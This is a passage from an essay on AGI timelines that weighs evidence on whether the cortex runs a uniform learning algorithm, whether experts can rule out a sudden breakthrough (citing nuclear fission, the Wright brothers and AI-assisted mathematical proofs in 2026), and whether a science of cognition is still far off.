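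Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, dispute the common reading of these results, that young cortex can take on any function. They argue that the auditory area may have needed no new computation, because it already detects signals and nobody showed that the animals used its new sensitivity to angles. They prefer an explanation that the original researchers had suggested, in which the primary sensory areas all perform similar operations on whatever input they get. This explanation weakens the idea of an infinitely flexible cortex, but it supports the fourth premise, at least for the senses, because the genes need to specify a procedure only once if hearing and vision both use it from the start.

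It is unclear how far the similarity extends. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is the most important area for planning and reasoning, and it differs more in structure from the sensory areas than they do from one another. Makin and Krakauer say nobody knows whether visual input would have had the same effect there.

Byrnes describes the whole cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections, much as an artificial neural network does. By "uniform" he means that anyone who thoroughly understood one area would be well on the way to understanding all the others. He accepts that areas differ in thickness, cell shapes and wiring, but compares these differences to the settings of a single program.

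His most interesting argument for this is that the older, three-layered parts of the cortex shade gradually into the newer six-layered parts, with working tissue at each intermediate stage, which would not be possible if the two ran unrelated algorithms. No series of useful programs leads smoothly from one that sorts lists to one that solves logic puzzles, whereas a neural network keeps working as parts of its layers are gradually removed. He adds that Transformers can learn to produce text, images, music or robot movements, so very different abilities do not require different algorithms.

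### The case for many mechanisms

Minsky's view that intelligence has no single trick contradicts the fourth premise. He developed this view into his "Society of Mind" theory, and based it partly on anatomy, since the brain has hundreds of regions with significantly different architectures, many of which contribute to different mental activities. Evolutionary psychology also supports him, since people in all known cultures have music, dance, pronouns and taboo words, and particular abilities tend to occupy the same places in everyone's brain. Nielsen replies that different structures can have a common cause, as in his example of gravitation. That shows a single principle is possible, but Minsky could accept this and still ask what the principle is.

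Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) raised a more detailed challenge in *The atoms of neural computation*. They observed that, after nearly four decades, neuroscientists still did not agree on whether a standard cortical circuit exists. In the *Frequently Asked Questions* that accompany the paper, they instead proposed a diverse set of building blocks and listed, as a preliminary guess, ten computations that the cortex might need. These include recognising patterns, holding things in working memory, putting events in sequence, routing information between areas, and variable binding. Variable binding means attaching a particular item to a placeholder, as a listener does on realising that "dog" is the subject of a sentence.

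Their anatomical evidence is stronger. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines (small outgrowths that receive signals) as neurons in the primary visual area. The mix of inhibitory cell types also differs sharply between the two areas. In the motor cortex, local connections run mainly from the upper layers down, while in sensory areas upward connections are prominent. When signals arrive in quick succession, most excitatory connections in the cortex weaken briefly, but some in the frontal cortex strengthen, which may help that area keep information active.

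Byrnes's point about Transformers is a fairly good answer to the list of ten computations, since one kind of network can learn to do many of them. The anatomy is harder to interpret. A 23-fold difference in spines could be a setting, like the number of inputs per unit in an artificial network. A connection that strengthens where others weaken might also be a setting, or it might make the circuit compute something different, and nobody can tell which without knowing what the circuit computes.

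The size of the genome does not settle which of the two views is right. Byrnes cites a map that divides the cortex into 180 areas. If every area ran the same algorithm with its own 100 16-bit settings, the settings would take up 36 kilobytes. If instead each area had its own thousand-line program, the programs would total 180,000 lines, or about 7 megabytes. Both fit within Nielsen's 16 megabytes, so his calculation is compatible with Minsky's view.

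### Neuroscience in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made some versions of cortical uniformity much harder to defend, though it has not settled the matter. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (Haueis and Margulies, 2026) reviews seventy years of research on Mountcastle's column and finds that it has persistently failed as a universal building block. Columns have no clear anatomical edges. Mountcastle later proposed a smaller unit, the minicolumn, but closer study showed that about 90% of the synapses involved connect to neurons more than 100 micrometres away from it. Many cortical areas do not respond in columns at all. Rats and squirrels have neurons that are highly selective for angle, but these neurons are not arranged in columns. Some squirrel monkeys lack the columns that separate input from the two eyes in other squirrel monkeys.

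That is evidence against the column as a unit of anatomy, but weaker evidence against a shared procedure. Rats can detect angles without columns, which is evidence that the computation does not depend on them. Some researchers have replaced the column with the "canonical microcircuit", a typical pattern of connections between types of neurons, with no fixed boundaries. They derived it from a cat's visual cortex, and Haueis and Margulies consider it an open question whether all mammals share it.

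Studies of genes and brain scans find systematic variation across the cortex. *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality* (2026) covers more than three million cells from nine regions of the human cortex. The genes that control how neurons handle calcium vary from front to back, and several families of receptors, the molecules that detect incoming signals, have different components in sensory areas than in areas that combine information from many sources. *Multimodal gradients unify local and global cortical organization* (2025) reports a similar gradient in microstructure and connections. These results show that the parts of the cortex are not identical, which Byrnes also believes. His comparison with settings would lead us to expect gradual change, but calcium and receptors also influence how neurons learn, so the settings may include the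 learning rule itself.

The most encouraging recent result for a simple principle comes from a computer model in *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* (2025). A network built to predict what it would see next developed connection patterns remarkably like those in a mouse's visual cortex, so a single objective accounted for a good deal of detailed wiring. However, the model covers only one area, and the paper still calls the extent to which cortical circuits are alike an "enduring question".

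Adam Marblestone, who co-authored the 2014 critique, has since become more sympathetic to Byrnes's account. In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, he describes the cortex as relatively simple and consistent in structure, and says much of the brain's innate complexity lies elsewhere.

### How much is there before learning starts

Byrnes names the neuroscientist Tony Zador among those who do not share his view. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), Zador argues that animals are born with highly structured brains, which let them act almost at once and learn very quickly. Evolution has in effect already done a round of learning, and each animal inherits the results. A newborn's brain would then be more like a trained model that needs some adjustment than a network with random weights.

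Zador's account is compatible with a small genome, since whatever evolution learned has to fit in the genes. But it suggests that a few megabytes of genetic instructions, tuned by millions of years of selection, might contain no more of a readable principle than a few megabytes of trained weights. Such instructions would be very hard for a person to write, even though they are short.

Byrnes answers that the inherited skills are mostly in other parts of the brain. He estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex and the cerebellum. The brainstem and the hypothalamus do not learn from scratch, and he thinks they produce the useful behaviour of newborns. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes them run. Byrnes cites a 2023 review according to which the cortex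 does not control a baby's eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond.

The evidence from babies is hard to use, as Byrnes admits. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns really copy an adult who sticks out their tongue. A three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may happen before birth. *Precision Functional Mapping of the Individual Human Brain Near Birth* (2025) reports that the cortex of newborns already has distinct areas, whose arrangement differs from baby to baby. Byrnes can accommodate this finding, because an innate layout does not imply innate knowledge, but it does show that learning begins in a brain that already has a good deal of structure.

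Byrnes argues that some of that structure must be dispensable, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage and people born without a cerebellum can live independently and hold down a job. Makin and Krakauer describe worse outcomes, with most children who have a stroke around the time of birth developing lifelong disabilities. Where language does recover after damage to the left half of the brain, it relies on matching areas on the right, which take part in language in healthy people too. If any piece of cortex could learn any task, one would expect children who have early strokes to do better.

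"Learning from scratch" would not by itself make the algorithm simple. Byrnes notes that the cortex could contain 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms and still fit his definition of the term. He relies on a separate claim, that the cortex is uniform, to rule that out.

His division of the brain also raises a difficulty for the idea of a core algorithm. The innate part supplies the signals that guide what the rest learns, and there may be hundreds or thousands of them. Marblestone gives rewards for play, exploration and attention to faces and voices as examples. He also mentions a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He thinks that such signals explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception, although the learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure. But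 if squirrels have the same algorithm, something else must explain why they cannot do science, such as the size of the human cortex, its training signals or the culture around it. If size is the main factor, the cortical algorithm is a good candidate for a core algorithm, because it only needs more computing power. If a child learns to speak and reason only because hundreds of innate signals direct its attention at the right moments, an AI developer would have to supply substitutes for those signals as well. Many innate signals, such as the appetite for salt, have nothing to do with intelligence, but nobody has a list of the ones that do.

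### From a working example to a program

The human brain shows that general intelligence does not need an enormous innate design. A person's genetic instructions fit into 750 megabytes, and a brain small enough to fit inside a head can learn language and science from a human upbringing. This is strong evidence against the view that a mind must be too complicated for people to build.

The small size of the genome is much weaker evidence for a core algorithm of a few thousand lines than for one that fits in megabytes, because reducing the estimate to kilobytes requires the cortex to be nearly uniform. That is a reasonable view of the sensory areas, but it is unproven for the areas used for planning and reasoning. The genome's size also doesn't show whether AI developers already use the important part of the algorithm. The code that trains an LLM is short and general too, and we can't determine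 from the genome whether the brain's algorithm is better or only different.

A working example also does not make the algorithm easy to find, and neuroscientists do not yet agree on what even one of the cortex's layers does. The brain's evolution does offer one hint. Evolution has no foresight, so every ancestor of the human brain, back to the first simple nervous systems, had to be useful to the animal that had it. At least one path to general intelligence therefore consists of steps that were each useful, and the example of the eight-part program showed that a search is much easier when each part helps on its own. But those steps helped animals to feed, escape and breed, and a researcher who reproduced one of them might see no improvement on any test that AI developers use.

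## The argument that a sudden discovery cannot be ruled out

Nobody knows how to turn what we know about the brain into a program, and many people conclude that such a program must be far off. But if nobody knows what is missing, nobody knows how much is missing either, and the last piece might turn up next year. That argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No accepted theory says how much new insight AGI still requires.
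2. Without such a theory, nobody can set a reliable minimum time for finding it.
3. Experts have thought breakthroughs were distant when they were close, so expert opinion can't supply a minimum either.
4. Therefore, nobody can exclude a discovery in the near future.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Hutter's theory defines an ideal agent but doesn't list the parts a practical one lacks, and Carmack's "half-dozen more insights" was an impression rather than a calculation.

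The second claim, that no one can set a minimum time for an insight, is also true. People can set a minimum only when they know that some step takes a long time. Building AI has a few such steps, since somebody has to write the code, get the chips and train the model, which can take months for a large system. Insight has none, because a researcher who has the right idea in the morning can write it down by the evening. But people can still estimate how likely an insight is, just as an insurer can say roughly how likely a house is to burn down this year without knowing the earliest date on which it could.

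The third premise depends on history.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

The best-known defence of this argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks that people in company hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, he notes, but it removes this fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

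He argues that AGI will have no such alarm. He writes that key technologies very often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to the scientists most closely involved. If so, people waiting for experts to agree that AGI is close may still be waiting when it is built.

Events since then have mostly supported him about the alarm. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists signals that people once proposed, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and driving cars. AI has since done all of these, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was a stronger candidate for an alarm. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes Yudkowsky's comment that people had named this result in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. But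 Williams also thinks the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

Without an agreed signal that AGI is near, the present calm is weak evidence of how far away it is. The lack of a signal does not show that AGI is near either, since there would also be no signal if it were far away. The calm may be even weaker evidence about a core algorithm, because a small group that few people follow could be working on it.

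### Nuclear energy

People who make this argument often mention Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time. On 11 September 1933 he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day. He later recalled that the speech irritated him and that he thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards, while crossing a London street. If an atom absorbed one neutron and released two, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would grow by itself.

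The story shows that an expert can call something hopeless just before someone sees how it might work. But Rutherford was right about the method he had mainly discussed, firing charged particles at atoms. Nearly all of them miss, so the process uses far more energy than it releases. He overlooked what neutrons could do, though his own laboratory had discovered them the year before. Szilard's idea was also incomplete, because he did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He spent years looking and had mostly given up by late 1938, when chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. The first chain reaction followed in December 1942, nine years after Szilard's idea.

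Yudkowsky instead uses the example of Enrico Fermi, who built that first reactor. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939, three years before it ran, Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The figure comes from Szilard's recollection that Fermi called the chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Within about two months, experiments in New York and Paris showed that splitting uranium releases spare neutrons, and Fermi was soon working on a reactor. One in ten events given a 10% chance should happen, so Fermi's estimate was hardly an error. The people closest to the work also changed their minds more than three years before the reactor ran.

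Fermi's earlier experiments are a stronger case. In 1934 his group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and split it without realising. They thought they had probably made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that same year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up. For more than four years, any good laboratory could have found that uranium splits, the key fact about nuclear energy, but the experts misread the evidence.

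### The Wright brothers

Yudkowsky also mentions that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two of them flew two years later. The story comes from a speech Wilbur gave in 1908, in which he said he had distrusted his predictions ever since.

Wilbur made the remark after a summer in which the brothers' new glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested some two hundred wing shapes, and their 1902 glider flew well. In 1899, when he first wrote to the Smithsonian Institution for literature on the subject, Wilbur had been sure that human flight was possible. His estimate of fifty years therefore reflected his mood after a setback more than a settled professional judgement.

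An attentive outsider would also have had some warning. Otto Lilienthal made many glider flights in the 1890s, and Samuel Langley's unmanned steam-powered models flew more than half a mile in 1896. But these signs are easier to recognize now than they were then. Langley's full-sized machine fell into the Potomac in October 1903 and again in December, nine days before the Wrights flew, and a newspaper reader could reasonably have taken those failures as better evidence of how close people were to powered flight.

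These histories support the third premise, since well-informed people did misjudge how close a breakthrough was. However, none of them involves a single idea that led straight to a powerful machine. The Wrights' longest flight in 1903 lasted 59 seconds, and they needed two more years to build an aeroplane that could stay up for half an hour. The bomb took a very large organisation years to build.

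### Missed breakthroughs and broken promises

These cases are also famous because the experts were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. Suppose experts consider a hundred problems to be decades from a solution, and five are solved within five years. A historian who studies only those five will find that the experts were wrong every time, even though they were right about the other 95.

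Many promised breakthroughs also failed to arrive. Since the 1950s, researchers have expected commercial fusion power within a few decades. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. When Yudkowsky's essay appeared, a reader on the forum MetaFilter objected that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been predicting it within ten years for longer than the reader had been alive.

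Mathematics has many false alarms too. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. Even very distinguished mathematicians have made such claims. Michael Atiyah announced a proof in 2018, but *Riemann hypothesis, the fine structure constant, and the Todd function* soon reported that his longer paper did not seem to hold up.

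Forecasts recorded beforehand are better evidence than anecdotes, and several were made before the Riemann hypothesis was proved on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros of a certain function, the inputs at which it equals zero, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do. In August, Anthropic asked its model Claude to attempt a proof. Claude gave up but made progress on the related question of how many zeros can be shown to lie on the line, and Anthropic reported that it had raised the figure to 67.2% by combining several known results. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved", and quoted the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who saw no pathway from such approaches to a proof. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently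 speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem, a group of famous problems that includes Riemann's, would be solved before the end of the year.

That is a very clear miss, but it has limits as evidence. Maynard was talking about particular approaches and may have been right about them. The superforecasters' 10% is no more of a mistake than Fermi's. There were also strong hints. In the preceding six months AI had solved a well-known problem of Paul Erdős's and the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium problems, and in October OpenAI had released 706 significant results at once. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared a month before the full proof. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker statement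 that keeps the zeros within a fixed distance of the line, but not necessarily on it. Even so, Williams reports that many people who followed the subject closely were surprised.

Selection bias in the examples doesn't defeat the argument, because a few real cases are enough to show that a discovery can be near even when experts are pessimistic. Showing that a discovery is likely would take a different kind of evidence.

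### "Someone would have found it already"

The strongest objection is that even if experts are often wrong, someone would probably have found a simple idea of enormous value already. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pressed this point in a long written debate with Yudkowsky and others in 2021. The participants borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's word "secret" for an important truth that few people know, and argued about how often such secrets exist in fields that many people have searched.

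Christiano combined two generalisations, that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work and that more people do that work when the possible reward is larger. If both hold, many people have looked wherever the reward is very large, and they have probably already found the small ideas with big effects. He thought the Wright brothers fitted this pattern. Others could have done what they did, but few tried, because a machine that stays up for a minute would not make anyone rich. Aeroplanes became valuable only after many improvements, and by then an industry was making them. On this account, such ideas stay undiscovered where the field is small and the first version is nearly worthless. Machine learning is now a huge industry in which even small improvements are worth a great deal.

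Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but denied that this means vast sums of money or a smooth series of useful predecessors. He said that sometimes twenty people are enough and sometimes two hundred, and that a core research team often gains little from growing past about fifty. Rob Bensinger, who took his side, added that even a perfectly efficient market can use only the information its participants have. He said the difficulty of discovering fission depended on physics, whatever the discovery was worth. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that if new facts very rarely have a large and immediate effect in other fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody can name it. He would expect the same in AI until someone pointed to a relevant difference.

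I find Shah's answer persuasive as a starting point, but the objection depends on people having searched in the right place. A hundred thousand engineers improving LLMs provide little evidence about ideas none of them has tried. Money can even reduce the search for alternatives, because a researcher who leaves a method that works gives up a good salary and easy publications. The relevant effort is the work on other kinds of learning algorithms, which is much smaller than the industry's total.

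Byrnes addresses the same objection in *Foom & Doom 1*. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier, but he gives some exceptions, a few of which fit much better than others.

- Wheeled suitcases became common only in the 1970s and later, thousands of years after the wheel. The idea is simple and was late, but it was worth only a modest amount, and its success depended on airports, smooth floors and the disappearance of porters.
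- The torpedo bat, a baseball bat with its thickest part moved towards the place where players usually hit the ball, became popular in 2025. Baseball teams pay well for small advantages, so it shows that people can miss a cheap improvement in a competitive field. The improvement was small, though.
- Bitcoin, which appeared in 2008 and 2009, combined cryptographic methods that were mostly at least ten years old. It later became worth more than a trillion dollars. But its first version had almost no value, and in 2010 somebody paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas.
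- Judea Pearl and others developed a simple framework for working out causes from statistics. It uses diagrams of arrows to show which measurements a researcher has to hold fixed. Statisticians had argued about cause and correlation for most of the century, so this is a good example of an elegant idea that came late to a large academic field. Nobody stood to make a fortune from it, however.

Byrnes also mentions nuclear chain reactions, but only as "arguably" an example. Bitcoin and Pearl's framework seem to me the most useful examples, because the ingredients of both were available for years and the hard part was seeing how to combine them. But no example has all the features of the case he is arguing for: a simple idea, a field that many well-funded people are searching, and an immediate and enormous effect. The list weakens Christiano's generalisations somewhat but does not refute them.

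Byrnes relies more on the example of the brain. Neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns, without success. The cortex does learn, so at least one valuable learning algorithm remains undiscovered. This is a good reply to the claim that such an algorithm would already have been found, though it is also evidence that finding one is hard.

### What the Riemann hypothesis now shows

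Byrnes's remaining example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when he wrote in 2025, even though a proof would bring a million-dollar prize and eternal fame. He imagined one person replying that companies would surely have solved it if they had put billions of dollars into it, and another that a problem so hard must have an extraordinarily intricate proof. He answered both with "Maybe! But not necessarily."

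Both replies look better now. The proof appeared less than four months after Anthropic described asking Claude to attempt the problem. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found it with Claude, released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It is 17 million lines long, which Williams thinks is probably more than all the Lean humans have ever written. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge called this version an "unreadable travesty of slop".

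A proof, like a working program, sets only an upper limit on length, since a much shorter one may exist. Mathematicians are also reading a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. It is also unclear how original Alpöge's proof is, because it is long and rough. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct but leaves the explanation of its new ideas to later work. So far, the Riemann hypothesis is an example of a long solution that people could not find, and it does not support the idea of a short one.

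### Short solutions that stayed hidden

Two other results from 2026 do support it. The clearer case is the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. It concerns maps that take a point in space to another point by means of polynomials, expressions built from the coordinates by adding and multiplying. Suppose that such a map never squashes space flat anywhere, so that no two points very close together land on the same spot. According to the conjecture, no two points at any distance land on the same spot either, and a polynomial map can undo the first one. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Alpöge set an earlier Claude model to work on it on 19 July. The model found a map in three dimensions for which the conjecture fails. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives it in full. With *x*, *y* and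 *z* as the coordinates, the three new coordinates are:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Anyone can check the important part, that the map has no inverse, with pencil and paper. The map sends two different points, (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The other condition is that a determinant, which measures how the map stretches space, must be the same non-zero number everywhere. A short calculation shows that it is always −2.

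Although this map takes only three lines to write, it would have been very hard to find by trial and error. Tao calculates that the determinant of a map of this kind could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, all of which must be zero. Three polynomials of the relevant degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust in total, far fewer than the number of conditions. A small change to a coefficient usually ruins the cancellation, so nobody could have found the map by getting one part right at a time. Many mathematicians also spent their time trying to prove the conjecture, which could lead them to a counterexample only by accident.

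The other case is the invariant subspace problem. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation (over the complex numbers) maps some line into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every reasonable linear transformation of Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional space used in quantum mechanics, also maps some smaller part of the space, other than the zero point alone, into itself. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by Claude, which proves that the answer is no. It builds a transformation as the limit of simpler ones that act on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, then shows that assuming it maps such a part into itself leads to a contradiction.

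The problem had been open since at least the 1950s, and experts had made serious mistakes about it. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer in 2013, but someone found a gap within days and they withdrew it. Per Enflo had settled a more general version in a 1987 paper of about a hundred pages, and he also claimed the opposite answer for Hilbert space in *On the invariant subspace problem in Hilbert spaces* (2023).

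The proof is short even in Lean, at 3,753 lines according to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026). The Riemann proof is about 4,500 times as long. Both proofs rely on a large library of earlier mathematics, so neither figure includes everything a beginner would need.

It is less clear how much of the idea was new. On 5 November Claude read a construction that OpenAI had used in October to settle a weaker version of the problem, and nine days later Claude had the proof. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the technical difference is that OpenAI's construction kept its building blocks separate, while Claude's connects copies of the same block through small disturbances. The five-page proof therefore completed an approach that OpenAI had just introduced. An observer in October would have seen progress, but probably not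 how little work remained.

These results show that capable people can fail for decades to find a solution they want, even when a short one exists. They don't establish how common this is, because a new search method will solve problems with short solutions first. Also, far fewer people ever worked on either problem than now work on machine learning.

### Checking a proof and testing an algorithm

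The comparison with mathematics also has a weakness that matters more than the number of searchers, which is that a mathematician can recognise a correct proof when it appears. Lean relies on a small program, called the kernel, to check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean's developers also recommend running several independent checkers, since two of them are unlikely to share the same bug. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one such checker accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. An AI system can therefore try a huge number of ideas and discard the failures. In its August attempt, Claude went through 650 ideas that did not work, with 60 copies of itself to examine them.

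Nobody can check a learning algorithm for general intelligence in that way, because there is no exact statement of what it has to achieve, comparable to the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's library. Each test also needs a training run, and a poor result may mean that the idea is bad, that the settings are wrong, or that the method needs a thousand times more data. Neural networks looked unpromising to most AI researchers for long periods, partly because computers were too slow to show what the networks could do.

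Slow and ambiguous tests make a core algorithm harder to find than a proof of the same length, and they give LLMs less of an advantage in the search than LLMs have in mathematics. But they also weaken the objection that someone would have found the algorithm already. A researcher may have published the right idea years ago, tried it on a small problem, obtained a mediocre result and moved on. Fermi's group similarly split uranium but misidentified the result.

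How far this argument applies depends on how much computing power the algorithm needs. If one consumer graphics chip is enough, as Byrnes expects, tests are cheap, and one person could make the discovery without anybody noticing. But tens of thousands of students and hobbyists have had the means to test such ideas for years, so their failure to find one is stronger evidence against the possibility. If the algorithm instead needs a large data centre before it does anything impressive, researchers could easily have missed it, but only a few organisations could now show that it works, and they would have to spend a great deal of money first.

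## The argument that an understanding of cognition is still far off

If each test of a learning algorithm is slow and hard to interpret, a researcher would do better to work out the right algorithm from a theory of how minds work. Many scientists think that nobody will build AGI without such a theory and that science is nowhere near having one. Their argument has two premises:

1. Building AGI requires a scientific understanding of cognition.
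2. That understanding is distant.

The conclusion that AGI is distant depends on two premises, that building AGI requires an understanding of cognition and that this understanding is far off. If the first is false, ignorance about the mind need not delay AGI. If the second is false, the understanding could arrive next year, with AGI soon after. The fact that we do not understand the brain establishes neither premise, though people often cite it as if it settled the matter.

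"Understanding" can also mean several things. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) cites three levels distinguished by the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. In a pocket calculator, the problem might be addition, the procedure is to add the digits from right to left and carry, and the parts are transistors. A core algorithm is a procedure, so discovering one requires some knowledge at the second level, whereas most of the evidence that understanding is far off comes from the third.

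### The complexity brake

In 2011 the computer scientist Mark Greaves and Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later a brain research institute, published the essay *The Singularity Isn't Near*. It responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machine intelligence would vastly exceed all human intelligence by about 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that faster chips would not be enough, because somebody also has to write the software. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes them as writing that such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition".

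They thought a "complexity brake" would delay that understanding for a long time. As scientists look more deeply into a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge and have to extend their theories in more complicated ways, so each advance makes the next one harder. Wladawsky-Berger (2015) quotes their view that this must end one day, since the brain is a finite set of neurons. But they expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near. The neuroscientist Christof Koch made a similar complaint in a review of a book by Kurzweil. Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* quotes him as saying that data about the brain grow exponentially while "our understanding increases sublinearly", and that basic questions about the cortex from 1962 remained unanswered fifty years later.

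Kurzweil replied that, judging by the size of the genome, the brain's design takes up only tens of millions of bytes. He attributed the rest of the brain's complexity to repetition, with about a billion similar pattern recognisers in the cortex. This answers the worry that the design is too big, but a small design could still be hard to work out. He also argued that a trend can outlast any one method. When vacuum tubes approached their limits, for example, the pressure to find a replacement grew. Engineers can measure that trend in computing power per dollar, but nobody has a comparable measure of progress towards a theory of the mind.

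The complexity brake has not been quantified either. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* objects that knowing progress is slow and that much remains to be done is not enough to tell whether science will get there by a particular date. It also notes that Allen and Greaves consider three ways to get the software: understanding the brain, duplicating one, or creating something equivalent from scratch. The third need not involve the brain, so they had to argue separately that AI research was far from succeeding.

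Allen and Greaves's main evidence was that AI researchers worked in the wrong order. Children acquire general knowledge first and specialise later, while researchers built systems with deep knowledge of narrow areas and tried to combine them. LLM developers have since adopted something like the child's order, first training a model on text about nearly everything and then adjusting it for particular uses. They did this without a theory of how children learn, so at least part of what Allen and Greaves thought was missing could be achieved without such a theory.

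Schwartz's estimate of a hundred Nobel prizes is also hard to turn into a date. There are three science prizes a year, so a hundred could mean 33 years of all prize-winning science or many centuries of work on the mind alone. In 2024 the physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, and half the chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold. AI has advanced from the programs of the 1980s to doing research mathematics, and only a few of the ideas behind that progress have won such recognition. In Neural Networks and Deep Learning, Nielsen approves of Schwartz's remark and takes it to mean that AI needs many simple and powerful ideas. If so, someone could still discover the last of them without warning.

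### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

Many neuroscientists hope that much larger data sets will speed up progress in understanding the brain. Jonas and Kording tested this hope on a system that people already understand completely, the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. A simulation based on this map is accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of the games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as an animal's behaviours and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the simulated chip.

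They began by destroying one transistor at a time, much as researchers infer what a brain area does from what an animal can no longer do after losing it. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. A neuroscientist might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong, but these transistors perform simple operations, such as adding, that aren't specific to any game.

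The other methods also found real patterns that were hard to interpret. Some transistors switched most often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some neurons respond best to edges at a certain angle, yet none of the five examples had a direct role in setting the brightness. A program that analysed the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of the whole chip to six underlying signals, some of these correctly matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but they didn't reveal how the chip processes information. None of the analyses produced the description that a student of electrical engineering learns, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, changes the contents of a few small stores and repeats.

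Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game, and they think that destroying transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also applied the methods without using what they knew about computers. But they had a perfect record of every wire and transistor, which nobody will have for a human brain any time soon, so the failure is good evidence that data alone is not enough.

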